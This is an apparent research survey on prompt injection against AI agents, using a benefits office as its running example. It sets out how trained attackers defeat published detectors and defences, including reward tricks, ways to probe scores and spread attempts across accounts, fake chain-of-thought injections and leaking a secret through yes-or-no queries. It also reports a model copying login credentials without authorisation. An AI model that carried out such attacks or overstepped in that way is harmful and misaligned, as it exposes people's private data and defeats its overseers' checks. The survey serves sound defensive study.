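When the assistant sends the claimant's address to the contractor in answer to an honest request, it has misjudged what it may share. A reward for proper disclosure addresses this failure because designers can label the details that belong in the reply and train the model on many such cases. The results depend on the labels, and what GPT-4 treats as proper disclosure may not match the law on benefit records, so an office would need cases checked by its own privacy staff.

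Even a model with good labels may be vulnerable to a recipient who asks strategic questions. A contractor might request the claimant's district, then the nearest bus stop, then the building's colour, and work out the address from answers that each look harmless. *Loyal Agents* points out that contextual norms do not cover an opponent who probes in this way.

Hidden instructions cause a different failure, because they redirect the model away from the user's task. Training in proper disclosure may help when an attacker requests something plainly out of place, such as another claimant's address. But the attacker can supply a false context, for instance by claiming to be that claimant's legal representative. *It Takes Two* warns that models trained with SelfCI may remain vulnerable to adversarial instructions and leaves that problem to future work.

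EchoLeak shows why judging the apparent recipient correctly may not be enough. Copilot was answering an employee who was entitled to see the files, so its answer could appear to pass the test of contextual integrity, but the real recipient was the server behind a link in that answer. A reward would have to count a link that carries data as a disclosure to whoever receives it, and the training cases would have to include such links. Using software outside the model to block links to unapproved destinations is more reliable, provided that no approved service will forward the data.

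The third cause is access to data that the task did not need. The assistant that answered the late-payment email, for example, could search every claimant's record. A reward can only make the model less likely to use that access, whereas access controls such as CivicShield's session tokens can remove it. Reddy and Gujral also recommend controls based on provenance, meaning where a piece of text came from. An office could use such a control to stop the assistant from opening other people's files whenever its context contained an email from outside.

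Lan and colleagues object that strict separation is often impractical because the information needed for a task may be mixed with unneeded information. AirGapAgent, which Bagdasarian and colleagues proposed in 2024, addresses this by having one model select the relevant data before a second model talks to outsiders. The second model cannot reveal data it was not given, but the first can still select more than the task requires.

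An assistant preparing a decision letter must judge which details from the claimant's file to include. It needs the claimant's address, but the same file may mention a relative's illness that the letter should leave out. If the assistant can access only that file, it may still include the illness by mistake, but it cannot disclose the office's other records.

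## Published defences tested by attackers that adapt

The developers of the guard models described earlier did not report tests against adaptive attacks. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) reports such tests on 12 other published defences. Most of their developers had reported attack success rates near zero. When the researchers adjusted their attacks to each defence, the success rate reached 90% or more for nine of the 12. The team included people from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and one of the 12 defences is a Google product.

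### The defences and the attacks

The defences are of four types:

- *Prompting defences* change the wording around untrusted text. Spotlighting marks which text the model should trust, Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text, and RPO adds a prompt optimised against known attacks.
- *Training defences* change the protected model's weights. Circuit Breakers, StruQ and Meta-SecAlign all train the model on examples of attacks.
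- *Detectors* are separate classifiers that look for attacks in what the model receives. The study covered Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor.
- *Secret-knowledge defences* depend on a check that the attacker is not supposed to know about. Data Sentinel has a second model repeat a secret word while it processes the suspect text, and treats a failure as a sign of injection. MELON runs the agent again with a different task. If the same tool calls appear in both runs, the retrieved text probably caused them, not the user.

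RPO and Circuit Breakers are meant to stop *jailbreaks*, in which a user tries to get content that the developer forbids. The other ten are meant to stop prompt injection.

In all the attacks, the attacker repeatedly proposes some text, scores the result and keeps what worked best. In the search attack, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrites earlier attempts and another language model scores each result from 1 to 10. The trained attacker is a language model without safety training. Each session has five rounds, in which it proposes a text, receives the defended system's output and a score, and revises the text. After 32 sessions on a case, GRPO updates the attacker's weights to favour whatever earned the best scores. The researchers also tried an attack that uses the model's internals to calculate which words to change, but they found this kind unreliable and used it only on RPO.

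| Defence | Type | Attack | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Prompting | Search | 99% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Prompting | Search | 95% |
| RPO | Prompting | Trained attacker | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Training | Trained attacker | 100% |
| StruQ | Training | Trained attacker | 100% |
| Meta-SecAlign | Training | Search | 96% |
| Protect AI | Detector | Search | 90% |
| PromptGuard | Detector | Search | 94% |
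| PIGuard | Detector | Search | 71% |
| Model Armor | Detector | Search | 90% |
| Data Sentinel | Secret knowledge | Trained attacker | over 80% |
| MELON | Secret knowledge | Search | 89% |

The search results come from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent works with simulated email, chat and travel bookings, some of which contain injected instructions. The agent in these rows ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro, except in the row for Meta-SecAlign, which is itself a model. The other rows use different benchmarks, so readers can't use the table to rank the defences. The figure for Data Sentinel measures how accurately the hijacked model did the attacker's task instead of the user's.

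The choice of protected model mattered at least as much as the choice of defence. With no added defence, the search attack succeeded in every case against Gemini 2.5 Pro and in 75% of cases against GPT-5 Mini. With a defence added, its success rate against GPT-5 Mini ranged from 47% to 81%, depending on the defence. AgentDojo's standard static attack never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini, with or without a defence, so a developer who tested with only that attack would have measured perfect security.

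Nasr and colleagues left out one family of defences, in which the agent fixes its plan before it reads any untrusted text. An injected instruction can't add a step to such a plan, so the attacks would have failed in most of the chosen cases. But these agents can do fewer kinds of task. For example, an assistant can't plan everything in advance if it must read a claimant's email to determine which record to open.

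### Detectors and human testers

Detectors are the easiest of these defences for an agency to buy, but they did poorly as a group. PIGuard stopped the most attacks, but the search attack still succeeded in 71% of cases, and the share of legitimate tasks that the agent completed fell from 74% to 39%. Protect AI reduced that share just as much and stopped fewer attacks. With PromptGuard, the agent still completed 72% of legitimate tasks, but the detector stopped only 6% of the attacks.

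The detectors increased the number of queries the attacker needed. The median successful search took 13 queries against the undefended Gemini model and between 21 and 46 with a detector in place. Nasr and colleagues conclude that detectors are useful against unsophisticated attackers, but report that stacking several did not solve the problem.

More than 500 people also took part in an online contest with $20,000 in prizes. They could watch the agent's actions as it processed their text, and each challenge was beaten by at least one person. The contestants and the search attack both attempted 29 of the same cases. The contestants collectively succeeded in all 29, compared with 69% for the search attack. This comparison favours the contestants, because many of them worked on each case and the search attack ran only once. Of the people who tried all 29, the best succeeded in 75% and two others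 did worse than the search attack.

An earlier government test had shown how much newly written attacks can matter. In January 2025 the US AI Safety Institute, since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), published results for an agent built on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, also tested with AgentDojo. The strongest existing attack succeeded in 11% of cases. Testers from the institute and its British counterpart then wrote new attacks for this agent, and the strongest succeeded in 81%. The agent was the same in both tests, so the 11% figure mostly reflected the weakness of the older attacks.

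### Why a fixed detector helps the attacker learn

Suppose the benefits office installs a detector that gives each email a score from 0 to 1 and blocks anything above 0.5. An attacker who can see the scores submits two versions of a hidden paragraph. The detector blocks both, but one scores 0.95 and the other 0.80. The attacker keeps the second version, changes it again and compares the new score with the old one, so even blocked messages help him improve the attack.

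A detector that returns only "blocked" or "allowed" gives the attacker much less information. Under GRPO, the attacker learns nothing from a group in which every message fails. If 2% of its early drafts get through, about 48% of groups of 32 will contain at least one success (1 − 0.98³²). If only 0.1% get through, about 3% will. A strong defence can therefore stall a trained attacker for a long time. But once the attacker finds a few successes, GRPO makes similar messages more likely, so the next groups contain more successes. Nasr and colleagues saw this pattern with Data Sentinel, where the attacker's scores stayed low until it found a few partial successes and then improved rapidly.

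An attacker can keep using what it learns until the detector changes. Many of the successful texts in the study resembled routine business notes, so a detector sensitive enough to flag them would also flag a lot of ordinary mail.

### Three ways to train an attacker against a strong defence

Other teams have published three trained attackers since October 2025. The main technical problem for all three is a shortage of early successes, which the teams solve in different ways.

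*RL Is a Hammer and LLMs Are Nails* (Wen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) describes RL-Hammer, an attacker trained with reinforcement learning, from the University of Maryland and Meta. An attacker trained with ordinary GRPO succeeded about 60% of the time against an undefended Llama model but almost never against defended ones. The researchers therefore trained the attacker against an easy model and the defended model at the same time. A text that works only on the easy model earns part of the reward, so the attacker has something to learn from, and some of what works on the easy model also works on the defended one. They also removed the usual penalty for drifting away from the original model, since an attacker does not need to remain a good general assistant.

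In the InjecAgent benchmark, the agent has only two tools, the one the user needs and the one the attacker wants. RL-Hammer succeeded there in 72% of cases against GPT-5, 77% against Claude 4 Sonnet and 92% against Gemini 2.5 Flash. The best hand-written attack never succeeded against GPT-5 or Claude 4 Sonnet, and succeeded in 5% of cases against Gemini 2.5 Flash. On AgentDojo, where the agent has many more tools, RL-Hammer's success rate was 51% against GPT-4o and 26% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and their makers have since released successors.

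AutoInject, which Chen, Zhang and Tramèr (2026), in *Learning to Inject*, built at ETH Zürich, has a very small attacker with 1.5 billion parameters. Its reward is

R = αs + βu + γp

where s is 1 if the agent carried out the injected task, u is 1 if it also completed the user's task, and α, β and γ are weights. The term p comes from another language model, which compares the new text with the best one so far and estimates the probability that the new one is better. Even when both texts fail, p can differ between them, so the attacker can make progress before its first success.

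| Protected model (AgentDojo) | Best hand-written attack | AutoInject |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 23.6% | 58.0% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 20.5% | 48.0% |
| GPT-5 nano | 1.6% | 11.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (banking tasks only) | 5.7% | 12.6% |

Successful attacks are hard to notice because the reward includes completing the user's task. GPT-5 nano completed 90% of users' tasks under attack and 80% without one. The rate was probably higher because AutoInject could try up to 260 texts per case and favoured those that left the user's task intact, not because the attack made the agent better at its job. In the benefits office, a caseworker who has received sensible answers to all of the morning's messages has little reason to look for an extra message.

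PISmith deals with scarce successes inside the training algorithm. Yin, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *PISmith*, at Pennsylvania State University, found that ordinary GRPO soon produced near-identical texts and stopped exploring. They added a reward for variety that is strongest while most attempts fail. They also gave extra weight to rare successes. If r is the share of attempts in a group that succeed, and r is below 0.5, PISmith multiplies the advantage of each success by

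1 + 4 × (0.5 − r)/0.5

With one success in a group of 15, the multiplier is about 4.5. It falls to 1 once half of the attempts succeed.

Yin and colleagues trained the attacker on just 100 question-answering cases and tested it on 13 sets of tasks, including summarising reports and answering questions from retrieved documents. Against Meta-SecAlign's 8-billion-parameter model, 87% of single attempts succeeded, compared with 48% for RL-Hammer and at most 7% for hand-written attacks. When either the variety reward or the extra weighting was missing, the rate fell to 9% or 57% respectively. They also trained attackers against other defences, this time protecting a small Qwen model:

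| Defence | Tasks completed without attack | Hand-written attack | PISmith, one attempt | PISmith, ten attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 85% | 92% | 100% |
| PromptArmor | 74% | 58% | 92% | 100% |
| PIGuard | 72% | 22% | 82% | 92% |
| PromptGuard | 66% | 25% | 89% | 96% |
| DataFilter | 63% | 22% | 49% | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | 55% | 12% | 52% | 63% |

PromptArmor, which cleans the input, stopped about a third of the hand-written attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, but made no difference against PISmith. DataFilter and Data Sentinel were the most effective against PISmith, but they also reduced utility the most. The injected tasks in this test were things like adding an advertisement or a phishing link to an answer, and a language model judged whether they had worked.

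Agents with realistic tools were harder to hijack. PISmith succeeded in 95% of single attempts against GPT-5 nano on InjecAgent but in only 24% on AgentDojo, where the agent has to pick the right tool and fill in details such as the recipient's address. But when Yin and colleagues added more varied cases to the attacker's training, the AgentDojo figure rose to 52%. Much of the apparent resistance therefore came from the attacker's narrow training. The researchers suggest that the same kind of attacker could also help train defences, as OpenAI has done with an attacker of its own.

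Results for Meta-SecAlign's larger model, which has 70 billion parameters, depended heavily on the attacker. On AgentDojo, AutoInject succeeded against it in about 22% of cases, while the search attack used by Nasr and colleagues succeeded in 96%. The search attack had more queries, a much stronger language model to write the texts, and access to the agent's full output. A developer who had tested only with AutoInject could have accurately claimed that the model withstood a trained attacker in nearly four out of five cases.

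### Activation consistency training

The papers that introduce some newer defences also test them against a trained attacker. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (Shah, Brinkmann and Angell, 2026) studies models that write out their reasoning before they answer. The method is meant to make the model's internal state the same whether or not an attack is present.

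Suppose the researchers have two copies of the late-payment email, one clean and one with the hidden paragraph. They run the clean copy through the original model and record its activations, the numbers that each layer of the network computes for each token. They then run the attacked copy through the model in training and adjust its weights to reduce

L = Σ ‖h(attacked) − h₀(clean)‖²

where h is the activations of the model in training and h₀ those of the original. The sum covers every layer, but only the last few tokens before the model begins to write. These tokens are formatting markers, so they are identical in both copies. At that point the trained model should be in nearly the state it would have been in if the hidden paragraph had never been there. A simpler alternative, output consistency training, teaches the model to write the same reasoning and answer for both copies.

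Shah and colleagues tested the defence by training an attacker from scratch against each defended model, allowing it about 19,200 attempts. The attacker's goal was to make the model start its answer with a particular word. After training, the attacker had eight tries at each test example, and the attack counted as successful if any of them worked.

| Model | Static attacks, after activation training | Trained attacker: no defence | Trained attacker: output training | Trained attacker: activation training |
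|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.2% | 100% | 80.6% | 63.0% |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.7% | 96.3% | 94.4% | 59.3% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 34.2% | 90.9% | 42.6% | 49.5% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 39.3% | 100% | 57.4% | 37.0% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 2.0% | 100% | 98.1% | 96.3% |

Activation training gave real protection on four of the five models. On Qwen3 8B, the attacker failed on about 41% of the examples, compared with 4% when the model had no defence. Gemma had almost no protection left, and another table in the same paper lists the attacker's success rate on it as 100%. The static results would have been misleading, because Gemma and the Qwen models all looked nearly immune in them.

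The static column averages single attempts and the other columns count the best of eight, so the extra attempts explain part of the gap. Yet against GPT-OSS, the average static attack succeeded slightly more often than the trained attacker did with eight attempts, so the trained attacker can't have been the strongest one available. The 37% is better read as a minimum. The defence also reduced GPT-OSS's accuracy on ordinary classification tasks from 89% to 72%, although Qwen3 8B lost less than a point.

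These tests used single questions and no tools. Shah and colleagues leave agents to future work, although a benefits office would mostly use agents. *Self-Reflection Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes an agent trained to resist injection. In one example from InjecAgent, RL-Hammer learned to make an undefended Llama model transfer money but failed against the defended version. One example is too few to estimate how often the defence would hold.

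### How many attempts does a real attacker get?

Defenders can object that these tests are too generous to the attacker. Someone outside a government office may be unable to send thousands of messages or see how the assistant responded, and may attract attention while trying. Nasr and colleagues deliberately set this objection aside because they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken with any amount of effort. They argue that a defence should not count as secure if a day's work on a cluster of rented chips can break it. That is a reasonable standard for calling a defence robust, but an agency also needs to know how much work an attack would take, and the published counts give some idea.

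| Attack | Attempts used for learning |
|---|---|
| Search attack (Nasr and colleagues) | Up to 800 on each case |
| AutoInject | Up to 260 on each case |
| PISmith | 15,000 on practice cases |
| Attacker used by Shah and colleagues | About 19,200 on practice cases |
| RL-Hammer | About 99,000 on practice cases |

The figure for RL-Hammer follows from its published settings: 310 training goals, eight attempts at each and 40 passes through the set.

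When the search attack succeeded, it usually needed far fewer queries than the limit of 800. In those cases, the median number of queries before the first success was between 14 and 46 against Gemini 2.5 Pro, depending on the defence, and between 38 and 110 against GPT-5 Mini. An attacker could spread 46 emails over several weeks without noticeably changing the volume of a benefits office's mail. The office would have a better chance of noticing the attacker if it kept a record of flagged messages, because a run of near-identical failures from one source is suspicious even when no single message is.

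Lack of feedback is a more serious obstacle. The search attack used the agent's full output and, for detectors, the confidence score. Chen and colleagues object that an attacker who hides instructions in someone else's data would not normally see that output. They also criticise RL-Hammer for assuming that the attacker can place a weaker model in the target's environment. AutoInject requires less information, but it still needs feedback on whether the injected action took place, and its main results also used feedback on whether the user's task succeeded.

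An outsider who emails the benefits office would not know whether the caseworker's task had succeeded. If his attack was meant to send him data, he would know whether it had worked by whether the data arrived, but a yes-or-no signal is the slowest kind to learn from. An attack meant to delete a claimant's messages might give him no signal at all. The published success rates are therefore probably too high for an attacker who learns only on the live system.

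But the attacker can do most of his learning elsewhere. PISmith needed 15,000 attempts to train, and then succeeded within ten attempts on nearly every new case against the same model. If the office's model is publicly available, an attacker can make those 15,000 attempts where the office's monitoring will not record them. Wen and colleagues tested how well attacks carry over between models. An attacker trained on the 8-billion-parameter version of Meta-SecAlign succeeded 99% of the time against the 70-billion-parameter version. One trained on GPT-4o succeeded 56% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Flash but only 1% of the time against GPT-5, and one trained on GPT-5 Mini never succeeded against GPT-5. Practice is therefore very effective on a close copy of the target but may not help at all on a different model.

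An office may therefore gain some protection from the parts of its system that an attacker can't copy, such as a private detector or unpublished usage rules. The results for MELON suggest that this protection is limited. On a Llama model, the search attack succeeded in 95% of cases with knowledge of MELON's design and in 76% without it.

Limits on attempts help most when each attempt is unlikely to succeed. In the human contest, about 1.1% of submissions got past MELON when the agent ran on GPT-5 at its medium reasoning setting. If attempts were independent, an attacker limited to 20 would have about a 20% chance of at least one success, and an attacker with ten email accounts and 20 attempts from each would have about an 89% chance. To enforce the limit, the office would have to recognise that the ten accounts belonged to one person, which is much harder than counting messages from a single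 address.

Limiting the number of attempts does much less against an attack that already works fairly often. In its 2025 test, the US institute repeated its attacks unchanged, and the average success rate rose from 57% on the first attempt to 80% within 25 because the model's responses vary. An attacker who has practised on a copy of the system may need only one email, which a limit would not block.

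## OpenAI's trained attacker and its use in hardening products

The company that makes a commercial model can practise attacks on it earlier, and with more information, than an outsider can. Beutel, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI described an early attempt at this in *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (2024). Indirect prompt injection was hard to test automatically because an attacker might want almost anything, and no single grader could judge every goal. Their method therefore generated the attacker's rewards automatically. OpenAI has since used trained attackers to harden a web browser and its main language models.

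### The Atlas browser

ChatGPT Atlas is a browser with an agent that reads pages, clicks and types for its user. OpenAI launched it in October 2025, and users soon posted prompt injections that worked on it. Fortune (2025) describes one that used buttons on a web page to tamper with the user's clipboard.

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), which appeared two months after the launch, explains how the company looks for such attacks itself:

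1. A language model acting as the attacker writes an injection, for example in an email.
2. A simulator runs the browser agent on a task in which it will read that email, then returns a record of the agent's reasoning and actions.
3. The attacker revises the email and runs the simulation again, several times if necessary, before it submits a final version.
4. Reinforcement learning rewards the attacker for versions that work.
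5. OpenAI trains a new version of the browser agent on the attacks, starting with those the current version fails to resist.
6. Engineers study the same records to improve monitoring, the safety instructions given to the agent, and other safeguards.

The record in step 2 includes reasoning that OpenAI doesn't show to outsiders, so its attacker can learn from near misses that an outsider would see only as failures.

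In OpenAI's demonstration, the attacker put an email in a user's inbox. When the user asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply, the agent sent the chief executive a resignation letter instead. The company reports that the attacker could steer the agent through harmful tasks of tens or even hundreds of steps and found strategies that human testers and outside reports had missed. Its account includes no success rates for the attacker, or for the agent before and after retraining.

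OpenAI's stated aim is to make prompt injection attacks harder and more expensive. It writes that prompt injection, like scams and social engineering, "is unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". Fortune (2025) reported that Brave, which makes a competing browser, also warned that all AI-powered browsers are vulnerable to such attacks. OpenAI advises users to give the agent narrow instructions and to keep it logged out of websites where possible. A caseworker who asks an assistant to answer the morning's messages cannot follow this advice, because the task is broad and the assistant must be logged in to do it.

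### How GPT-Red learns

*GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger version of the attacker. The team includes Milad Nasr, who led the study of 12 published defences, and Yuxin Wen, who led the work on RL-Hammer. They started from GPT-5.5, then OpenAI's best model, and used about as much computing power as the company had used for the reinforcement-learning stage of its recent products. They call this the largest safety training run ever documented.

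To get enough scenarios, the researchers took tasks from the ordinary training of OpenAI's models and gave GPT-Red control of one part of each. For example, if the task were to answer the late-payment email, GPT-Red might control only its body. It would see the caseworker's request, the original email and a goal, such as getting the assistant to send private data to an outside address. It could test drafts a limited number of times on the *defender*, the model under attack, before submitting one final text.

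GPT-Red receives no reward if automatic checks find that its text breaks the limits of the scenario. Otherwise, it is rewarded if the final text achieves the goal. The defender is rewarded for resisting the attack and completing its original task, so it cannot succeed by refusing everything.

In an experiment with an attacker that had no special training, repeatedly testing and revising one attack worked better than making the same number of separate attempts, especially when the attacker had many queries. GPT-Red also writes programs that test several variants at once. In one exercise, the defender had to protect a secret number, and GPT-Red learned to find it by narrowing the range with successive queries. Fourteen yes-or-no answers are enough to identify any four-digit number, so a model can leak a secret without ever stating it.

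An attacker trained against a single defender often settled on a narrow set of attacks. The researchers therefore trained GPT-Red against many defenders with different weaknesses, which made probing each one more useful than repeating the same attack. In an early run with nine defenders, attacks that worked on one did not always work on the other eight.

The scenarios also vary, covering web search, email and calendars, software tools, and coding agents that read files an outsider could have altered. Some attacks are images, such as a receipt containing instructions. Others are direct injections, in which GPT-Red writes a user message meant to make the defender break one of its operator's rules. GPT-Red has had less training on images, attacks spread over several messages, and jailbreaks.

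The defenders learn in the same run as the attacker, an arrangement known as *self-play*. The attacker's success rate rises when it finds a new approach and falls when the defenders learn to resist it, so it has to look for another. In a controlled experiment on direct injections, a smaller GPT-5 model became more robust, and did so faster, when trained against an attacker that kept learning than when trained against fixed attackers. This is the clearest evidence that training the attacker improves the defence, because the comparison changed little else. In *CoER*, a related study, Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) caution that joint training can still leave exploitable weaknesses.

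### How strong is the attacker?

OpenAI's announcement of the model, *GPT-Red* (2026), compares it with people who had entered a public competition in indirect prompt injection. GPT-Red found a working attack on GPT-5.1 in 84% of the scenarios, compared with 13% for the people. OpenAI ran this test on its own copy of the competition.

GPT-Red's special training explains only part of that gap. An ordinary GPT-5.5 did about as well as the people when it wrote a single attack, and much better when it could test drafts on GPT-5.1. Wallace and colleagues point out that people may think of scenarios or kinds of attack that GPT-Red would not consider. In a separate test of ten data-theft tasks against a coding agent, GPT-5.5 kept up with GPT-Red on the easier tasks but stalled on the harder ones.

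GPT-Red also attacked a working AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. It practised on a simulation, then got the real agent to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, order a new item worth more than $100 and offer it for 50 cents as well, and cancel another customer's order. For the price cut, GPT-Red used false information to make its message appear to come from a trusted administrator. The forged approval from a supervisor in the benefits office would exploit the same weakness, and checking the sender against a list of administrators kept outside the conversation could stop both attacks.

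One attack GPT-Red found, called "fake chain-of-thought", imitates the notes a model writes while reasoning, so the defender may treat the attacker's conclusion as its own. Outside researchers Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell independently found the same kind of attack and published it in March 2026, so OpenAI cannot assume that it alone knows about the attacks GPT-Red finds.

### How well does GPT-5.6 resist attack?

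OpenAI used attacks from GPT-Red to train GPT-5.6, a family of models it released in July 2026. Sol is the largest of these. OpenAI had already used weaker versions of the attacker on earlier models, starting with GPT-5.2 according to the paper and GPT-5.3 according to the post. The table shows how often attacks succeeded. Its first two rows come from OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model, which instead gives the share of attacks resisted.

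| Test | Kind of attack | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connected services, such as email | Indirect, already known | 35.1% | 0.0% |
| Search and tool calls | Indirect, already known | 57.7% | 9.0% |
| Fake chain-of-thought | Direct, saved from an earlier attacker | 94.8% | 4.1% |
| GPT-Red's direct injections | Direct | Not given | 0.05% |
| Competition scenarios, with GPT-Red testing its drafts | Indirect, adaptive | Not given as a share of attempts | About 3.8% |

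The 0.05% figure covers only direct injection. An assistant that answers claimants' emails mostly faces indirect injection, for which the published rates are higher, as TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) also notes. The 3.8% is an average over all attempts, whereas GPT-Red's 84% on GPT-5.1 is the share of scenarios in which it found a working attack, so the two can't be compared directly.

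The Decoder points out that a rate of 3.8% would still add up over hundreds of attempts. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have about an even chance of succeeding at least once in 18. Wallace and colleagues consider their rate higher than a real product's would be, because they tested the model without the other safeguards that normally surround it.

The researchers also tested whether GPT-5.6 could resist attacks and handle tasks that it had not trained on. They trained it on the weaker half of one collection of attacks and kept the stronger half for testing. They also withheld some sets of tasks from training, including all those involving coding agents. GPT-5.6 resisted from just over 50% to 89% of the attacks, depending on the group. Its resistance therefore transferred to unfamiliar attacks and tasks, but nearly half the attacks in the hardest group appeared to succeed,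 although scoring errors may account for some of these. The model resisted every human-written attack from the competition. The researchers checked the one recorded failure and found that it was a grading mistake.

None of these tests used a new attacker trained against GPT-5.6. GPT-Red learned on models up to GPT-5.5, and GPT-5.6 then trained on GPT-Red's attacks, so the test favours the defence. Shah and colleagues, by contrast, trained an attacker from scratch against each model they had defended. The 3.8% is probably closer to a minimum for an attacker with the resources to do the same. Wallace and colleagues expect stronger models to help them train stronger attackers. The safety report for the next model, GPT-6 Astra, describes new rounds of jailbreak testing with OpenAI's latest internal attackers.

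OpenAI measured all the success rates above itself. It keeps GPT-Red private so that criminals cannot use it, which also prevents outsiders from repeating the tests. Outsiders supplied some of the test material, including the competition's scenarios and human-written attacks. Another test, Tensor Trust, comes from an online game, although its lead author, Sam Toyer, is now one of GPT-Red's authors. The GPT-5.6 report includes outside tests of other safeguards, such as those against jailbreaks.

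### Did the model become less useful?

A model trained to ignore instructions in emails and documents could easily start ignoring legitimate ones too. It might disregard the guidance notes on a benefits form, for instance, and fill the form in wrongly. OpenAI says it tested for unnecessary refusals and found normal capabilities unaffected, but it published no figures with that statement. It also did not say whether the tests included tasks where the model should follow a document's instructions.

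To measure whether training with GPT-Red's attacks makes a model less able to do legitimate tasks, OpenAI would have to train two otherwise identical models, one with the attacks and one without, and compare how many such tasks each completed. General benchmark scores cannot isolate this effect. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 60.5 on a test of professional health questions, up from 51.8 for GPT-5.5, but OpenAI changed much else between the two models.

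A model that resists injection can still exceed its authority when no attacker is involved. In OpenAI's tests of coding agents, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond the user's intentions more often than GPT-5.5, though still rarely. In one case it copied stored login credentials to another machine without authorisation to keep a job running. An assistant that did this in a benefits office could expose claimants' records.

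### Google and Anthropic

*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes a comparable programme that Google has run on Gemini. Choquette-Choo and Nasr worked on that programme before they worked on GPT-Red. Wallace and colleagues group it with earlier projects that either instructed an ordinary model to attack or trained an attacker on narrow goals in few settings. The study of 12 published defences, which shares several authors with Google's work, came out later that year. Its search attack succeeded in every case against Gemini 2.5 Pro with no added defence.

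Anthropic also uses reinforcement learning to train its Claude models to resist malicious text. The blog SuperAlign, citing Anthropic's documents, reports that with safeguards on, injections in a browser succeeded about a tenth as often against Claude Opus 4.6 as against Opus 4.5. The figure is second-hand, and Anthropic has since replaced Opus 4.6. The blog also describes how outside researchers hid instructions in a file that made Claude Cowork, an agent for office tasks, send out private data through a permitted connection. As with EchoLeak, the available route for sending data out mattered as much as the model's resistance.

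The Decoder considers GPT-5.6's remaining failure rate similar to that of Opus 4.5. Such comparisons are rough because each company chooses its own attacks, tasks and number of attempts.

### How long does a fix take?

OpenAI has not published how long it takes to protect users after discovering an attack. The Atlas account shows that a retrained agent had reached all users within about two months of the browser's launch, but it does not give the date of the discovery that prompted the update. When OpenAI announced GPT-Red in July 2026, it was still testing new safeguards for the vending machine.

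The dates of OpenAI's main models give a rough idea of how often it retrains them. The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) is dated 23 April, and the GPT-5.6 report is dated 9 July, 11 weeks later. If a company released a model every 11 weeks and stopped adding new attacks to the training data four weeks before each release, the fix for an attack discovered just before the cutoff would arrive four weeks later, and the fix for one discovered just after it would arrive 15 weeks later. The average delay would be nine and a half weeks.

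One round of training may not be enough. The success rate of known attacks against search and tool calls fell from 57.7% for GPT-5.1 to 43.2% for GPT-5.2, 30.3% for GPT-5.4 and 9.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but some of these attacks continued to work through several releases.

Attackers can move much faster. In the study by Nasr and colleagues, the median successful search against Gemini 2.5 Pro took fewer than 50 queries, which software can send in hours. The developer can make up for slow retraining only if it finds the attack well before anyone else. If OpenAI finds an attack ten weeks before it releases the fix, and an outsider finds the same attack six weeks after OpenAI does, users are exposed for four weeks. If the outsider finds it first, users are exposed for more than ten weeks.

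Safeguards outside the model can be changed sooner. For example, GPT-5.6 follows written instructions about when to ask for a user's approval, and OpenAI can revise them without retraining the model. In OpenAI's tests, Sol scored 99% on asking for confirmation before high-stakes messages and 98% before financial transactions. On the day it learned of an attack, a benefits office could require approval for every email that contains an address, though its caseworkers would then have to read each draft carefully.

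An agency that rents its model benefits from the developer's retraining only when it moves to the new version. When researchers replayed a set of GPT-Red's attacks on OpenAI's models, the attacks succeeded up to nearly twice as often on the earlier GPT-5 versions. An agency that stays on an old version for several months adds that delay to the developer's own.

OpenAI retrains the model periodically. Its weights stay the same between releases, so an email that hijacks the assistant one day can do so again the next. A detector that updated itself during use could respond the same day, provided somebody had noticed the leak, but it would have to learn from live traffic, where blocked requests have no outcome to learn from and attackers can supply misleading examples. In OpenAI's simulations, a program or another model judges whether each attack succeeded, and the company can test a new model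 before anyone relies on it. OpenAI can also use attacks observed on real users, but these change the defence only when the company releases a new model or revises a safeguard.

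## Training attacker and defender together: CoER and its predecessors

OpenAI trained GPT-Red and its defenders in the same run but keeps the attacker private, so outsiders cannot check how much the joint training contributed. Researchers working with open models have published smaller versions of this joint training, along with their rewards, settings and comparisons.

### ARLAS

*Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Model Agent Safety* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes ARLAS, a system built mainly at Google. It trains two models, an attacker and an agent that carries out tasks on simulated web pages. The agent's instructions include invented private details about its user, such as a password. At each step, the attacker adds text to the page and the agent chooses an action, such as filling in a field. A program then checks whether the action contains any of the private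 details. The run ends when the agent leaks a private detail, completes its task or reaches five steps.

The agent earns 1 for completing the task without a leak and −1 for anything else. The attacker earns 1 for a leak and −1 for anything else. Both sides lose when the agent fails the task without leaking data, so the attacker gains nothing by only confusing the agent. The researchers call this a zero-sum game, although the two rewards don't always sum to zero.

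Neither model could do much at the start, so the researchers recorded 10,000 runs by larger models, kept those in which one side achieved its goal, and trained the smaller models to imitate them. They then updated both models with GRPO over 15 rounds.

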